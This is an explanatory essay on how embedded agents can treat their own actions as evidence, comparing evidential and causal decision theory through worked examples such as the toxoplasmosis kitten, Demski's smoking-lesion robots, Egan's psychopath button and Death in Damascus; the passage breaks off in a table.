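# How embedded agents learn about themselves from their own actions

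## How an action can be evidence about the agent

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses between actions according to how much it prefers their outcomes, such as a person, a robot or a trading program. An embedded agent is part of the environment it acts in and is produced by the same processes as everything else there. Genes, upbringing, lack of sleep and the air in the room all affect a person's brain, and some of them also affect how the person's day turns out. The person's actions are therefore evidence about those causes, and the person can notice this evidence. A man who snaps at a colleague over nothing may conclude that he is more tired than he thought.

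That inference is ordinary, but it is less clear whether he should reason the same way before he speaks, keeping his temper partly because doing so would be a sign that he is rested. Philosophers have argued over this at least since 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about an agent whose choice someone has already predicted. AI researchers took up the subject later, because a program that models the world it runs in must also model itself.

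### Agents outside and inside their world

Most formal models of choice avoid the issue by placing the agent outside its world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls such agents dualistic and gives the example of Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. Because he is not in the game, nothing in it can explain why he pressed a button, and he can work out how to win without thinking about himself.

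The standard mathematical version of Alexei is AIXI, an idealised learning agent with unlimited computing power that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At every step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It considers every program that might be computing its environment. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more, and AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the weighted mixture. Each program takes AIXI's actions as input and does not predict them, so an action cannot be evidence for one program over another. If AIXI presses a button and a lamp lights up, the light eliminates every program on which that press would have left the lamp dark, but the press itself eliminates none. AIXI can learn a great deal about its environment this way, but it cannot learn about itself because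 none of its hypotheses are about AIXI.

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with a second character, Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She has no clean input and output channels, is smaller than her world, is made of the same kind of parts as the rest of it, and can reason about and change herself. Her action is also a fact about her environment, so a theory she holds about that environment can have implications for what she will do, and she tests the theory by acting.

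*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a learning rule. Each of the embedded agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself. A hypothesis assigns a probability to the agent's next action and then, given that action, to its next percept. At each step the agent reweights the hypotheses twice, first by the probability each gave to the action and then by the probability each gave to the percept. A dualistic agent does only the second reweighting. The agent's self-model is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions about its next action.

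An agent that treats its own actions as data to be explained can, in theory, fail to learn a very simple environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) modify AIXI to treat its actions this way and call the result joint AIXI. They then consider an environment that returns the agent's last action as its reward. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever it does, but for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on it. Such sequences follow no computable pattern, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. They also show that rescaling the probabilities to sum to one fixes the problem in deterministic environments.

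### The hidden-state model

A much smaller model is enough to work out what an act can reveal. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe a single decision with three quantities: a hidden state s, an action a and a percept e. The hidden state is some fact about the agent or its world that the agent cannot observe when it decides, and that may influence both what the agent does and what happens to it. The three fit together as

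P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a)

From left to right, the factors describe the hidden state, how that state makes some actions more likely than others, and how the state and action together produce the percept. A dualistic model lacks the middle factor, P(a | s), which expresses the agent's beliefs about how it tends to act in each state. This factor has to give every action some probability, since the agent can't condition on an event of probability zero.

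An agent with this model can evaluate an action in two ways. It can condition on the action, updating the probability of each hidden state by Bayes' rule: P(s | a) = P(a | s) P(s) / P(a). Or it can treat the action as an intervention, written do(a), which sets the action to a and deletes the factor P(a | s) from the product. The action then no longer depends on its causes, so it provides no evidence about them, and each hidden state keeps its prior probability P(s).

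Each procedure has a theory of rational choice built on it. Under evidential decision theory (EDT) the agent chooses the action with the best expected outcome conditional on the news that it performs that action. Under causal decision theory (CDT) it chooses the action with the best expected effects, and leaves its beliefs about whatever the action does not cause as they were. If u(e) is the value of a percept, the two theories score an action as follows:

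EDT: V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) Σₑ P(e | s, a) u(e)

CDT: V(a) = Σₛ P(s) Σₑ P(e | s, a) u(e)

One formula uses P(s | a) where the other uses P(s). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts auspicious acts with efficacious ones and gives an example of evidence without influence. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is a reason to expect heads on the next toss, although the first toss does not affect the second.

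Everitt and colleagues mention that looking at cat pictures online may be both a way of procrastinating and evidence of bad air in the room. They give no numbers, but suppose an office worker thinks the probability of bad air is 0.3. She knows that in any given hour she procrastinates this way with probability 0.6 if the air is bad and 0.2 if it is good. The probability that the air is bad and she procrastinates is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the probability that the air is good and she procrastinates is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the total probability that she procrastinates is 0.32. If she notices that she is looking at cat pictures, the probability of bad air rises to 0.18 / 0.32 = 0.5625. If she works through the hour instead, it falls to 0.12 / 0.68, or about 0.18.

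Odds make the arithmetic simpler. Before she acts, the odds on bad air are 3 to 7. Procrastination is three times as likely in bad air as in good, so an hour of it multiplies the odds by three, to 9 to 7, which is 0.5625 again. For any two hidden states,

P(s₁ | a) / P(s₂ | a) = [P(s₁) / P(s₂)] × [P(a | s₁) / P(a | s₂)]

and the last ratio is the only thing about the act that matters. How common the act is makes no difference. If she procrastinated a tenth as often in either kind of air, with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02, an hour of cats would still leave her at 0.5625. If she did it ten times as often in bad air as in good, the same hour would take her to 0.81. And if she gave in with probability 0.6 whatever the air was like, she would stay at 0.3 and learn nothing.

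A real intervention produces that last case artificially. If a psychologist pays her enough to look at cat pictures for an hour, she will do it whether the air is good or bad, so she can't infer anything about the air from having done it.

The two theories now lead to different choices. Suppose an hour of cat pictures is worth 1 unit more to her than an hour of work, and bad air gives her headaches worth −10 units whatever she does. Under EDT, the cat pictures score 1 − 5.6 = −4.6 and work scores −1.8, so she should work. Under CDT, the cat pictures score 1 − 3 = −2 and work scores −3, so she should look at the cats. Her choice doesn't change the air, so in this example, at least, following EDT means she gives up an hour's pleasure and gains only a more cheerful belief about the air.

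CDT gives sensible advice here only because the model lists the air as a hidden cause. A modeller could leave the air out and record only that a headache accompanies 56% of her hours of cat pictures and 18% of her hours of work. EDT's scores would not change, but CDT's would become identical to them, because CDT would treat the cat pictures as the cause of the headaches. Everitt and colleagues make this point about their model in general, and add that it is an open question how to decide which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

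### Before and after the act

Once the woman has spent her hour on the cats, that hour leads to the same conclusion under EDT and CDT. Suppose opening the window means a loss of 4 units from cold and noise, but prevents a loss of 10 units from another hour of bad air if the air is bad. Opening it is then better if the probability of bad air is above 0.4. In the morning that probability was 0.3, so she was right to leave the window shut. Now it is 0.5625, so she should open it under both theories, provided that her tendency to open windows doesn't itself depend on whether the air is bad.

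In the model that Everitt and colleagues build for agents that act many times in a row, every embedded agent's past actions are evidence about the hidden state. The causal agent plans with the probability of the hidden state given its history, which includes its own earlier actions as well as its percepts. The do(a) operation cuts the link to the hidden state only for the action being evaluated. Meulemans and colleagues describe CDT as updating on percepts and not on actions, but this description fits planning, where the action is still hypothetical, and not actions already taken. Oddly, a causal agent that has decided to spend an hour looking at cat pictures can foresee that it will give bad air a probability of 0.5625 as soon as it has looked at them, yet it plans with 0.3 now.

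Evidential agents treat acts they have not yet performed as evidence, just as they do past acts. Everitt and colleagues distinguish an agent that conditions on its next action from one that conditions on its whole plan, and so treats the kind of agent it is as evidence. Suppose the woman has two hours ahead of her, with the same tendencies in each. Before she does any work, she puts the probability of bad air at 0.18 if she conditions on working through the first hour, and at 0.10 if she conditions on a plan to work through both. The distinction does not matter for a causal agent, because it gets no evidence from interventions, no matter how many it plans.

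Critics of EDT find this reasoning absurd. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, observes that patients who reasoned this way would avoid the doctor to make serious illness less likely, and that people would tamper with barometers to prevent storms. A defender of EDT can reply that an act that is more likely in one hidden state than in another is evidence about that state, and that an agent should not ignore this evidence just because the state causes the act and not the reverse. This reply is stronger when the hidden state concerns other agents. Meulemans and colleagues base their agents on EDT partly because agents with a common origin, such as copies of one AI model, tend to behave alike, so one agent's decision to cooperate is a reason to expect the others to cooperate.

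Some of the quarrel may be about what sort of event a choice is. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, discusses a suggestion by the causal inference theorists Meek and Glymour that everyone should use conditional probabilities, and that the two camps disagree only over whether the agent's act counts as an intervention. If it does, conditioning on it yields CDT's answers. Schwarz objects that nothing guarantees that the agent can make such interventions. This looks like a serious objection for an embedded agent. An intervention needs a cause that is independent of the hidden state, like the psychologist's money, and an agent whose deliberation is itself a product of the hidden state may have no such cause.

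Everitt and colleagues judge CDT and EDT by how well the agents that follow them end up. CDT does worse in Newcomb's problem, and EDT does worse when a pleasant act is a symptom of a parasitic infection but not a cause of it.

### What the hidden state can be

In the office the hidden state was a fact about the room. It may just as well be a trait of the agent, such as an infection or a lack of conscience that makes certain acts tempting. Or it may be the program the agent runs, in which case an act is also evidence about what every other agent with the same program will do. (The causal graphs of Everitt and colleagues do not fully capture this last link, as they concede, because the connection between two copies of a program is logical and not causal.)

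An action can also be evidence about whether the agent is working properly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always goes left and could go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Machines far from anyone who could repair them need this kind of knowledge. Everitt and colleagues mention space probes, which must check and maintain themselves.

Sometimes an agent can simply look such facts up. With an air-quality meter on her desk, the woman would know the state of the air, the cat pictures would give her no further evidence, and EDT and CDT would agree. But no embedded agent can look up everything that shapes its behaviour. It is smaller than its world, so it cannot store a complete description of that world. It cannot store a complete description of itself either because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, a complete self-model would have to be as big as the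 whole agent. The agent can at best infer what its self-model omits, and sometimes its best evidence is what it has just done.

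## An action that is a symptom of a parasite

In the toxoplasmosis problem, a thought experiment, a pleasant act is a sign of an illness but does not cause it. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. Someone hands the agent a kitten, and the agent must decide whether to pet it. Petting feels nice, but people with the parasite are more likely to do it. Everitt and colleagues take the problem from a 2013 report by Alex Altair. Newcomb's problem can make EDT look like simply the better theory, and they use the toxoplasmosis problem to counter that impression.

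### The kitten and the cigarette

Most of the literature discusses an older version, the smoking lesion. In that version, a gene or lesion causes both smoking and cancer, but smoking does not cause cancer. The agent mildly enjoys smoking, very much wants to avoid cancer, and must decide whether to smoke. Everitt and colleagues find this confusing because people now know that smoking causes lung cancer. *Smoking Lesion*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, also advises readers to start with toxoplasmosis.

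Suppose that 20% of people have the parasite, which works by giving them an urge to pet kittens. 90% of infected people and 10% of healthy people feel this urge when they see a kitten. People with the urge pet the kitten with probability 0.9, and people without it do so with probability 0.1. Petting is worth 1 unit, and having the parasite is worth −10 units.

An infected man pets the kitten with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and a healthy man with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Bayes' rule then gives

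P(parasite | pets) = 0.164 / 0.308 ≈ 0.53

P(parasite | refrains) = 0.036 / 0.692 ≈ 0.05

Under EDT, petting scores 1 − 5.3 = −4.3 and refraining scores −0.5, so the man should not pet the kitten. Under CDT, the probability of the parasite stays at 0.2 whatever he does, so petting scores 1 − 2 = −1, refraining scores −2, and he should pet the kitten.

Almost everyone sides with CDT here. Imagine a thousand people who follow EDT and a thousand who follow CDT. Their decision theory doesn't affect whether they catch the parasite, so about 200 people in each group are infected. The EDT followers never pet a kitten, and their average payoff is −2. The CDT followers always do, and their average payoff is −1. In Newcomb's problem, EDT followers can point out that they end up richer, but here they are infected just as often and miss out on petting the kitten.

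### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells, Richard Jeffrey and Paul Horwich all replied, in somewhat different ways, that EDT does not give this bad advice. Their argument is known as the tickle defence. In the example, the parasite makes people pet kittens by producing an urge, which the man can notice before he acts. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) defines a tickle as a reliable signal of the underlying state. A person who has noticed the tickle already has whatever evidence the act could have given him.

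The odds that the man has the parasite start at 1 to 4. The urge is nine times as likely in an infected person as in a healthy one, so noticing it raises the odds to 9 to 4, a probability of 0.69. Petting adds no further evidence, because people with the urge pet with probability 0.9 whether or not they are infected. The urge therefore screens off the act from the parasite. Under EDT, petting now scores 1 − 6.9 = −5.9 and refraining scores −6.9, so the man pets the kitten. If he looks at the kitten and feels no urge, the probability of the parasite falls to 0.03. Petting then scores 0.7 and refraining scores −0.3, so he still pets it.

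Not every hidden cause produces a feeling, so Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always has another kind of sign, a metatickle, which is a proposition about the agent's own beliefs and desires. According to Huttegger, Eells assumed that a hidden cause can lead a rational person to an act only by giving him beliefs and desires that make the act look best, and that the person believes the cause works this way. If he also knows what his beliefs and desires are, he learns nothing more about the cause from his act. Jeffrey applied the idea to the end of deliberation. A person acts on the beliefs and desires he has by then, so the act provides no information beyond them.

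The tickle defence matters a good deal to Arif Ahmed, one of EDT's most thorough defenders. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Ahmed holds that agents should choose an act only for its value as evidence, whether or not it causes the outcome. Because EDT doesn't need causal information, he thinks it preferable unless somebody can show that CDT gives better advice. A realistic medical case in which EDT told people to give up a harmless pleasure would show that. According to Wolfgang Schwarz's commentary *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Ahmed answers the smoking lesion with the tickle defence. If the gene leads people to smoke by making them want to, an agent who knows what he wants can smoke without learning anything new about his genes.

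Ahmed uses the defence more narrowly than Eells and Jeffrey did. They hoped to make EDT agree with CDT in Newcomb's problem as well, whereas Ahmed accepts that the two theories disagree there and thinks EDT is right. He needs the tickle defence only where the hidden cause works through ordinary desires, which is also where the defence is most believable.

Some people conclude that the example never separated the two theories. *The Smoking Lesion Doesn't Really Distinguish EDT from CDT*, a forum post, argues that the problem is ill defined if the lesion affects people's ability to reason, because some strategies may not be open to them. One commenter asked whether the agents could just check if they enjoy smoking. The reply was that they can in only some versions of the problem, and that there is no consensus about which version is the real one.

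### How well the agent must know itself

The defence requires assumptions about both how the parasite works and what the agent can find out. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) lists its key ideas. A rational agent's choices depend only on his beliefs, desires and deliberation, and he knows this. He is also fully, or at least sufficiently, aware of all three, perhaps because he has watched himself deliberate.

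"Aware enough" is a high standard in the kitten example. Suppose the man's sense of his own urges is right 95% of the time, whether or not he has one, and he seems to feel one now. The probability that he has the parasite is 0.68 if he pets the kitten but only 0.31 if he refrains, because holding back so easily suggests that he had no urge after all. Under EDT, petting scores −5.8 and refraining scores −3.1, so he refrains, as he did without introspection. With these numbers, his sense of his urges has to be right about 99.3% of the time before EDT recommends petting the kitten.

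Suppose the parasite slightly weakens self-control as well as producing urges, so that infected people with the urge pet with probability 0.95 and healthy people with the urge do so with probability 0.85. Even if the man is certain that he has the urge, petting still raises the probability of the parasite to 0.72 and refraining lowers it to 0.43, so EDT again recommends refraining. Eells could answer that the man is not choosing in a fully rational way, since part of the parasite's influence on him bypasses his beliefs and desires. That is fair, but it limits the defence to cases where the parasite affects the act only through beliefs and desires.

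David Lewis objected to this limit in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981). He granted that the defence may show that a fully rational agent never faces this kind of problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought that a theory of decision should also apply to people who are only partly rational, and that we can reasonably ask whether their methods of deciding will lead them to good choices. The man with the unreliable sense of his own urges would still be better off petting the kitten, whether or not he is infected, but according to EDT he still shouldn't pet it.

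Huttegger sees the largest gap in how Eells and Jeffrey describe deliberation. Eells did not explain whether the beliefs and desires in the metatickle are those the agent starts with or those he forms while deliberating, and Jeffrey did not explain how the agent's final beliefs and desires arise from the initial ones. Whether an agent can arrive at a suitable metatickle depends on how deliberation proceeds over time, which Brian Skyrms and Huttegger have both modelled.

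Another difficulty arises if the man can choose whether to attend to his feelings. He knows that if he does, he will pet the kitten whatever he finds, for an average score of −1. If he avoids noticing and then refrains, he scores −0.5 by his evidential reckoning. So before he looks inward, EDT gives him a reason not to, and he would give up nearly half a unit of score to remain ignorant. Everitt and colleagues find the same reluctance in a version of Newcomb's problem, where their evidential agents decline to look inside a box. An evidential agent therefore can't be relied on to acquire the self-knowledge that the defence requires, and must already have it for the defence to work.

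*Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* (Abram Demski, 2017) proves a version of the defence that requires less introspection. The agent needs to know only its mixed strategy, the probabilities with which it is about to choose each act, and not why it has those probabilities. If they are the only direct cause of the act, they screen it off from whatever caused them, and each act has the same expected value under EDT as under CDT. A man who knows that he is about to pet the kitten with probability 0.9 has learned as much as if he had felt the urge. The proof requires that every act have at least a small probability, so that EDT can condition on it, and that nothing outside the agent influence the outcome of the random choice.

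Demski says philosophers have long understood how the two theories coincide for agents with good introspection. They keep the theories separate because, as Lewis argued, a decision theory should still be usable when introspection fails. Demski doubts that advanced AI systems would face any fundamental barrier to introspection. He later added a warning to the post because its framework could not express a puzzle called XOR blackmail, in which he thinks causal and evidential reasoning really do differ.

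### Robots that do not know what they like

Earlier in 2017, Demski had tried to construct a case where the tickle defense fails. He considers the traditional smoking lesion problem ill-posed because it assumes that people with the lesion smoke more often, but if everyone follows EDT, nobody smokes, with or without the lesion. The kitten example has the same flaw. The probabilities 0.82 and 0.18 may describe the general public, but they don't describe the thousand EDT followers, who never pet kittens.

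*Smoking Lesion Steelman* repairs the story by making the agents robots with two parts. (In forum slang, a steelman is the strongest version of an argument that one might otherwise dismiss.) One part holds the robot's beliefs about the world. The other combines those beliefs with the robot's utility function, which measures how much the robot values each outcome, and picks an act. The first part cannot access the utility function or observe the second part's calculations. Each robot therefore acts on its preferences without knowing what they are, and can learn about them only from what it does.

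The factory has made equal numbers of two kinds of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, and the others value it at −1 because cigarettes cost money. Both kinds value being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on it, whether it smokes or not. The robots know all this, but they have not seen the list.

A smoke-lover that follows CDT puts the probability of its own destruction at 0.5. It smokes because smoking scores 10 − 50 = −40 and not smoking scores −50.

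EDT has no such simple answer, because what smoking reveals depends on how often each kind of robot smokes. Suppose every robot smokes now and then as an experiment, with some tiny probability ε. If smoke-lovers smoked no more often than that, smoking would reveal nothing, and each smoke-lover would have good reason to smoke. If they smoked all the time, a cigarette would be a death notice, and each would have good reason to abstain. Demski concludes that they settle in between, at a rate just above ε where the two options score the same. A commenter worked out the rate in general, and for equal numbers of robots it comes to 1.5ε. A robot that smokes is then a smoke-lover with probability 0.6, so smoking scores 10 − 60 = −50, exactly as much as not smoking. (If 95% of the robots were smoke-lovers, the same commenter's calculation would have them smoking about half the time.)

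So the evidential smoke-lovers pass up almost every cigarette, and the hunter destroys all of these robots anyway. Demski thinks EDT gives the wrong answer here. Having each robot choose a policy when it is made would not help, because it learns nothing more about its preferences afterward. He admits that the robots are badly designed, but thinks they are a tolerable model of how people can be ignorant of their own values, and not an unrealistic extrapolation of current AI systems.

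Johannes Treutlein replied, in a comment on *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, that ignorance of this kind can be used to argue against CDT just as easily. In his version, the robots do not mind being destroyed. Smoking gives a smoke-lover 10 units of pleasure and then makes it ill, which is worth −100, unless the hunter destroys it first. For the other robots, smoking is worth −100. Not smoking is worth 0 to every robot.

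Only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke under these payoffs. A smoke-lover that follows EDT reasons that if it smokes, it is almost certainly a smoke-lover, so the hunter will destroy it before the illness starts. It therefore values smoking at about 10. A smoke-lover that follows CDT keeps its probability of being a smoke-lover at 0.5, values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and abstains. But the hunter destroys every smoke-lover, so this agent would have gained 10 by smoking.

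Another commenter defended CDT by retelling the story. In a kingdom of good and evil people, nobody knows which kind he is. A magic sword leads good people to heroic deeds, which they value at 10, and makes evil people itch for life. A good man who believes that most people are evil seems right to leave the sword alone. If the thought of heroism gave him a warm feeling, he could infer that he was good and take the sword, but that would require introspection, which the robots do not have. The retelling makes CDT's caution look sensible to the man deciding, but good people who leave the sword alone still end up worse off than good people who take it.

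Treutlein traced the trouble to the way the robots calculate. A smoke-lover considers the possibility that it is not a smoke-lover, but it scores even that possibility with a smoke-lover's utilities, because its decision-making part has no others. Its preferences therefore affect its choice. If the robot instead scored each possibility with the utilities it would have in that case, its choice would no longer depend on its real preferences or give any evidence of them. This would remove the puzzle, but the robot could no longer act on what it actually likes.

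Demski accepted much of this. In a sequel he described a forgetful football fan who can never remember which team is his, but who nearly always buys the right team's merchandise on impulse. When the fan is choosing between mugs for several teams, he would do well to trust whichever purchase he is about to make. If he follows CDT, he ignores what his choice reveals, concludes that any given mug is probably the wrong one, and buys nothing. Demski thinks EDT confuses evidence with influence, and that CDT avoids this mistake but wrongly discards the evidence.

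He suggested a rule that separates the two. The agent should first update on the news that it has chosen an act, then ask whether that act has the best effects given its new beliefs. An act that passes is permissible. He soon recognised this rule as ratifiability, a condition Jeffrey had proposed decades earlier. In the kitten example, only petting passes. After updating on petting, the man scores petting at −4.3 and refraining at −5.3. After updating on refraining, he scores petting at 0.5 and refraining at −0.5. In the original robot story, only smoking passes for a smoke-lover. In Treutlein's version both acts pass, so the rule allows the better choice but doesn't require it. A smoke-lover that expects to smoke is confident that it is a smoke-lover, so it is happy to smoke, while one that expects to abstain remains unsure and abstains.

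### Seeing a doctor before meeting a kitten

So far the agent has made a single choice. Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that make several in a row, and here EDT divides. At each step an agent values an action by the utility of the percept that follows, plus the value of carrying on from there, weighted by how probable each percept is. The agents differ only in what they condition that probability on. If h is the history so far, a the next action, e the next percept and π the policy, which says what the agent will do in every situation it might meet, the probabilities are

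SAEDT: P(e | h, a)

SPEDT: P(e | h, π)

SCDT: P(e | h, do(a))

SAEDT stands for sequential action-evidential decision theory, SPEDT for sequential policy-evidential decision theory and SCDT for sequential causal decision theory.

Sequential toxoplasmosis shows the difference. Before any kitten appears, the agent may pay a doctor 1.2 units to test for the parasite and safely remove it. If he stays at home instead, he meets a kitten with probability 0.5. If no kitten turns up, he soon finds out whether he is ill. The other numbers are the same as before.

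An agent who follows SAEDT plans to stay away from any kitten he meets, and he knows that doing so will lower his estimate of the probability that he has the parasite to 0.05. If no kitten comes, his estimate will still be 0.2. Staying at home therefore scores 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × (−2), or about −1.26. Seeing the doctor scores slightly better, so he goes.

Under SPEDT the agent treats his whole plan as evidence before he leaves the house. He plans not to pet a kitten, and people who wouldn't pet one tend to be healthy. He therefore considers the parasite less likely, even in futures where he never sees a kitten, so he skips the doctor and saves the fee. Under SCDT he doesn't treat his plan as evidence about the parasite. If he stays at home he may as well pet any kitten he meets, which scores −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, so he too sees the doctor.

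| Theory | What it uses as evidence besides the past | Staying at home | Seeing the doctor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEDT | the next action | −1.26 | −1.20 | doctor |
| SPEDT | the whole policy | −1.14 | −1.20 | home |
| SCDT | nothing | −1.50 | −1.20 | doctor |

Everitt and colleagues get the same pattern with different numbers. Half of all agents are infected, and seeing the doctor subtracts 4 from an agent's score. Staying at home scores about −4.3 under SAEDT and −3.5 under SPEDT, so again only the SPEDT agent skips the doctor.

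The score for SPEDT depends on an idle action in the model. To condition on a policy, the agent discards every possible history in which he violates it and sees how many of the remaining ones contain the parasite. In Everitt and colleagues' model, when no kitten appears, the agent still takes a second action, a yes or no that affects nothing and is equally likely to be either. When he conditions on a policy of always answering no, he therefore discards half of the histories without a kitten. Without the idle action, staying at home scores −1.4 with the numbers used here and −5.1 with theirs, and the SPEDT agent sees the doctor in both cases.

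The informal story holds up better than the formula. The agent's disposition not to pet kittens is supposed to reassure him, and he has this trait whether or not he meets one. If he conditions on the trait itself, the probability of the parasite is 0.05 from the start, staying at home scores −0.5, and seeing a doctor isn't worth the price.

Everitt and colleagues count a plan as evidence only if it is time-consistent, meaning that the agent would still want to carry it out when the moment came. Without this restriction, an agent might seem able to make any good news more probable just by planning. For example, it could make rain less probable by resolving to do something wildly out of character whenever it rains. That plan does not qualify because, once it is raining, the bizarre act is usually not the best one available. A plan to leave kittens alone does qualify, because an evidential agent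 with a kitten in front of him would prefer not to pet it.

Everitt and colleagues judge decision theories by results, and they prefer one that wins by making crazy decisions to an elegant one that loses. The SPEDT agent does badly by that standard. One person in five has the parasite, and intending to avoid kittens doesn't get rid of it, so a population that stays at home and pets no kittens averages −2, whereas going to the doctor would have meant −1.2. Since CDT fails the same test in Newcomb's problem, they conclude that neither EDT nor CDT is the final answer for an embedded agent.

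A proponent of the tickle defence would dispute half of that verdict. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the parasite affects the agent's behaviour directly rather than through an urge he could notice, so their evidential agent lacks information that most people holding a kitten would have. How well this defends EDT depends on whether an embedded agent can rely on having that information, and the man with the kitten needed to be right about his urges more than 99% of the time.

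## A button that only a psychopath would press

The man with the kitten gained 1 unit by petting it whether or not he had the parasite, so under CDT he didn't need to estimate how likely he was to have it. In other problems, the hidden state also determines what the act will cause. An agent following CDT then has to estimate the hidden state before it chooses, and its evidence may include the choice it is leaning towards.

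In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2005 draft, published 2007), Andy Egan describes a man named Paul who is debating whether to press a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul would much rather live in a world without them. But he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button, and he would rather share the world with psychopaths than die.

### Paul changes his mind

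Suppose living in a world without psychopaths is worth 10 to Paul, dying is worth −90, and not pressing the button is worth 0. He thinks he is a psychopath with probability 0.95 if he presses it and 0.05 if he doesn't. Under EDT, pressing has an expected value of 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 90 = −85, so he should not press.

Under CDT he needs a single probability of being a psychopath, which he then uses for both options. That probability depends on his act credence, the probability he gives to his own pressing while he is still making up his mind. (Some philosophers deny that a deliberating agent can have such a thing, but most writers on the button assume that it can.) If his act credence is x, he is a psychopath with probability 0.95x + 0.05(1 − x) = 0.05 + 0.9x, and

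CDT: V(press) = 10 − 100(0.05 + 0.9x) = 5 − 90x

When Paul is sure he won't press, x is 0 and pressing scores 5, so he should press. When he is sure he will, x is 1 and pressing scores −85, so he should not. The options tie at x = 0.056, where he gives himself a probability of exactly 0.1 of being a psychopath.

In Egan's case, Paul still thinks he is probably not a psychopath while he is deciding whether to press the button, so CDT recommends pressing it. Egan thinks pressing is plainly irrational. CDT's slogan is to do what you expect will bring about the best results. But its formula uses the agent's present beliefs about what each act would cause, even if the agent knows that performing the act would change those beliefs. Following the formula can therefore lead Paul to perform an act that he confidently expects to kill him.

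Egan tells a similar story about Mary, who wants to shoot Alfred. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −10 and not shooting is worth 0. She has been practising, and Alfred is large and slow, so she thinks she would probably hit him if she were to shoot. But most people who shoot have a brain lesion that also spoils their aim at the critical moment, so if she does shoot, she will probably miss. CDT recommends shooting here too. Egan concedes that some people don't find Mary's shot irrational, but he says nearly everyone agrees that it would be irrational for Paul to press the button. He also compares Paul to someone who hears from a reliable oracle that a rabid dog will bite him. That man should get vaccinated and wear thick clothes rather than waste effort poisoning the neighbours' dogs, however sure he feels that poisoning them would work.

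These cases left Egan without a decision theory he accepted. He had become a causal decision theorist because he thought following EDT led to the wrong choice in the smoking lesion, and he wrote that he wished he had a replacement for CDT.

Schwarz thinks the button argument involves an easily overlooked connection between rational choice and rational credence. The formula for Paul's beliefs shows one such connection, since he can be confident that he is not a psychopath only if x is small, that is, only if he is confident that he won't press. But if he follows CDT, and knows that he does, he can't stay confident that he won't press once he has seen that CDT recommends pressing.

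### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper had published a problem with the same circularity in 1978. A man in Damascus meets Death, who says he will come for him tomorrow. The man knows that Death's appointment book is based on highly reliable predictions of where he will be, and he has to decide whether to stay or flee to Aleppo. He flees and finds Death waiting there, because the book had listed Aleppo.

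Suppose surviving is worth 100, the trip costs 10, and the predictions are perfect. If the man's act credence in going to Aleppo is y, then y is also the probability that Death will be in Aleppo. Under CDT,

V(stay) = 100y

V(go) = 100(1 − y) − 10 = 90 − 100y

Whether he expects to stay or go, he should do the opposite. The two options tie at y = 0.45, where each scores 45.

That score is strange, since the man is certain to die in either city. He could actually average 45 if he chose by flipping a fair coin that Death could not predict. He would then survive half the time and pay for the trip half the time, which gives 50 − 5. CDT values his options as though he had such a coin, because it treats his choice as independent of where Death is.

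Under EDT, staying scores 0 and going scores −10, so the man stays and saves the fare. *Cheating Death in Damascus* instead proposes functional decision theory, under which an agent asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome. If Death's prediction comes from running the same function, the output determines both where the man goes and where Death waits, so again he may as well stay.

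### Choices that an agent can stand by

Jeffrey's condition of ratifiability, which Demski later rediscovered, was an early attempt to deal with decisions that change an agent's beliefs. An option is ratifiable if it still looks best after the agent has updated on choosing it. Jeffrey distinguished deciding from acting, so the agent can treat its decision as evidence and then compare the acts it could still perform.

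He meant the condition to bring EDT into line with CDT in Newcomb's problem, where a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has put the million in the opaque box only if he expected the agent to take that box alone. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time. An agent that has decided to take only the opaque box expects $900,000, but would expect $901,000 from taking both, so its decision is not ratifiable. An agent that has decided to take both expects $101,000 and would expect $100,000 from the opaque box alone, so taking both is the only ratifiable decision.

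Neither of Paul's options passes this test. He scores refraining above pressing (0 against −85) after deciding to press, and pressing above refraining (5 against 0) after deciding to refrain. The man in Damascus has no ratifiable option either, so both men need some further rule.

Egan considered a rule he called lexical ratificationism, under which an agent should choose among its ratifiable options if it has any, and otherwise follow EDT. This rule gives the popular verdict in both kinds of case. The man with the kitten pets it, since petting is his only ratifiable option, and Paul doesn't press the button.

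Egan rejected the rule all the same, because of a type of case with three options that he owed to Anil Gupta. Suppose that Samantha can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or refrain. One brain lesion leads people to smoke cigars and another leads people to smoke cigarettes, and they affect what each choice is worth to her:

| Samantha's condition | Cigars | Cigarettes | Refraining |
|---|---|---|---|
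| Cigar lesion | 9 | 10 | 0 |
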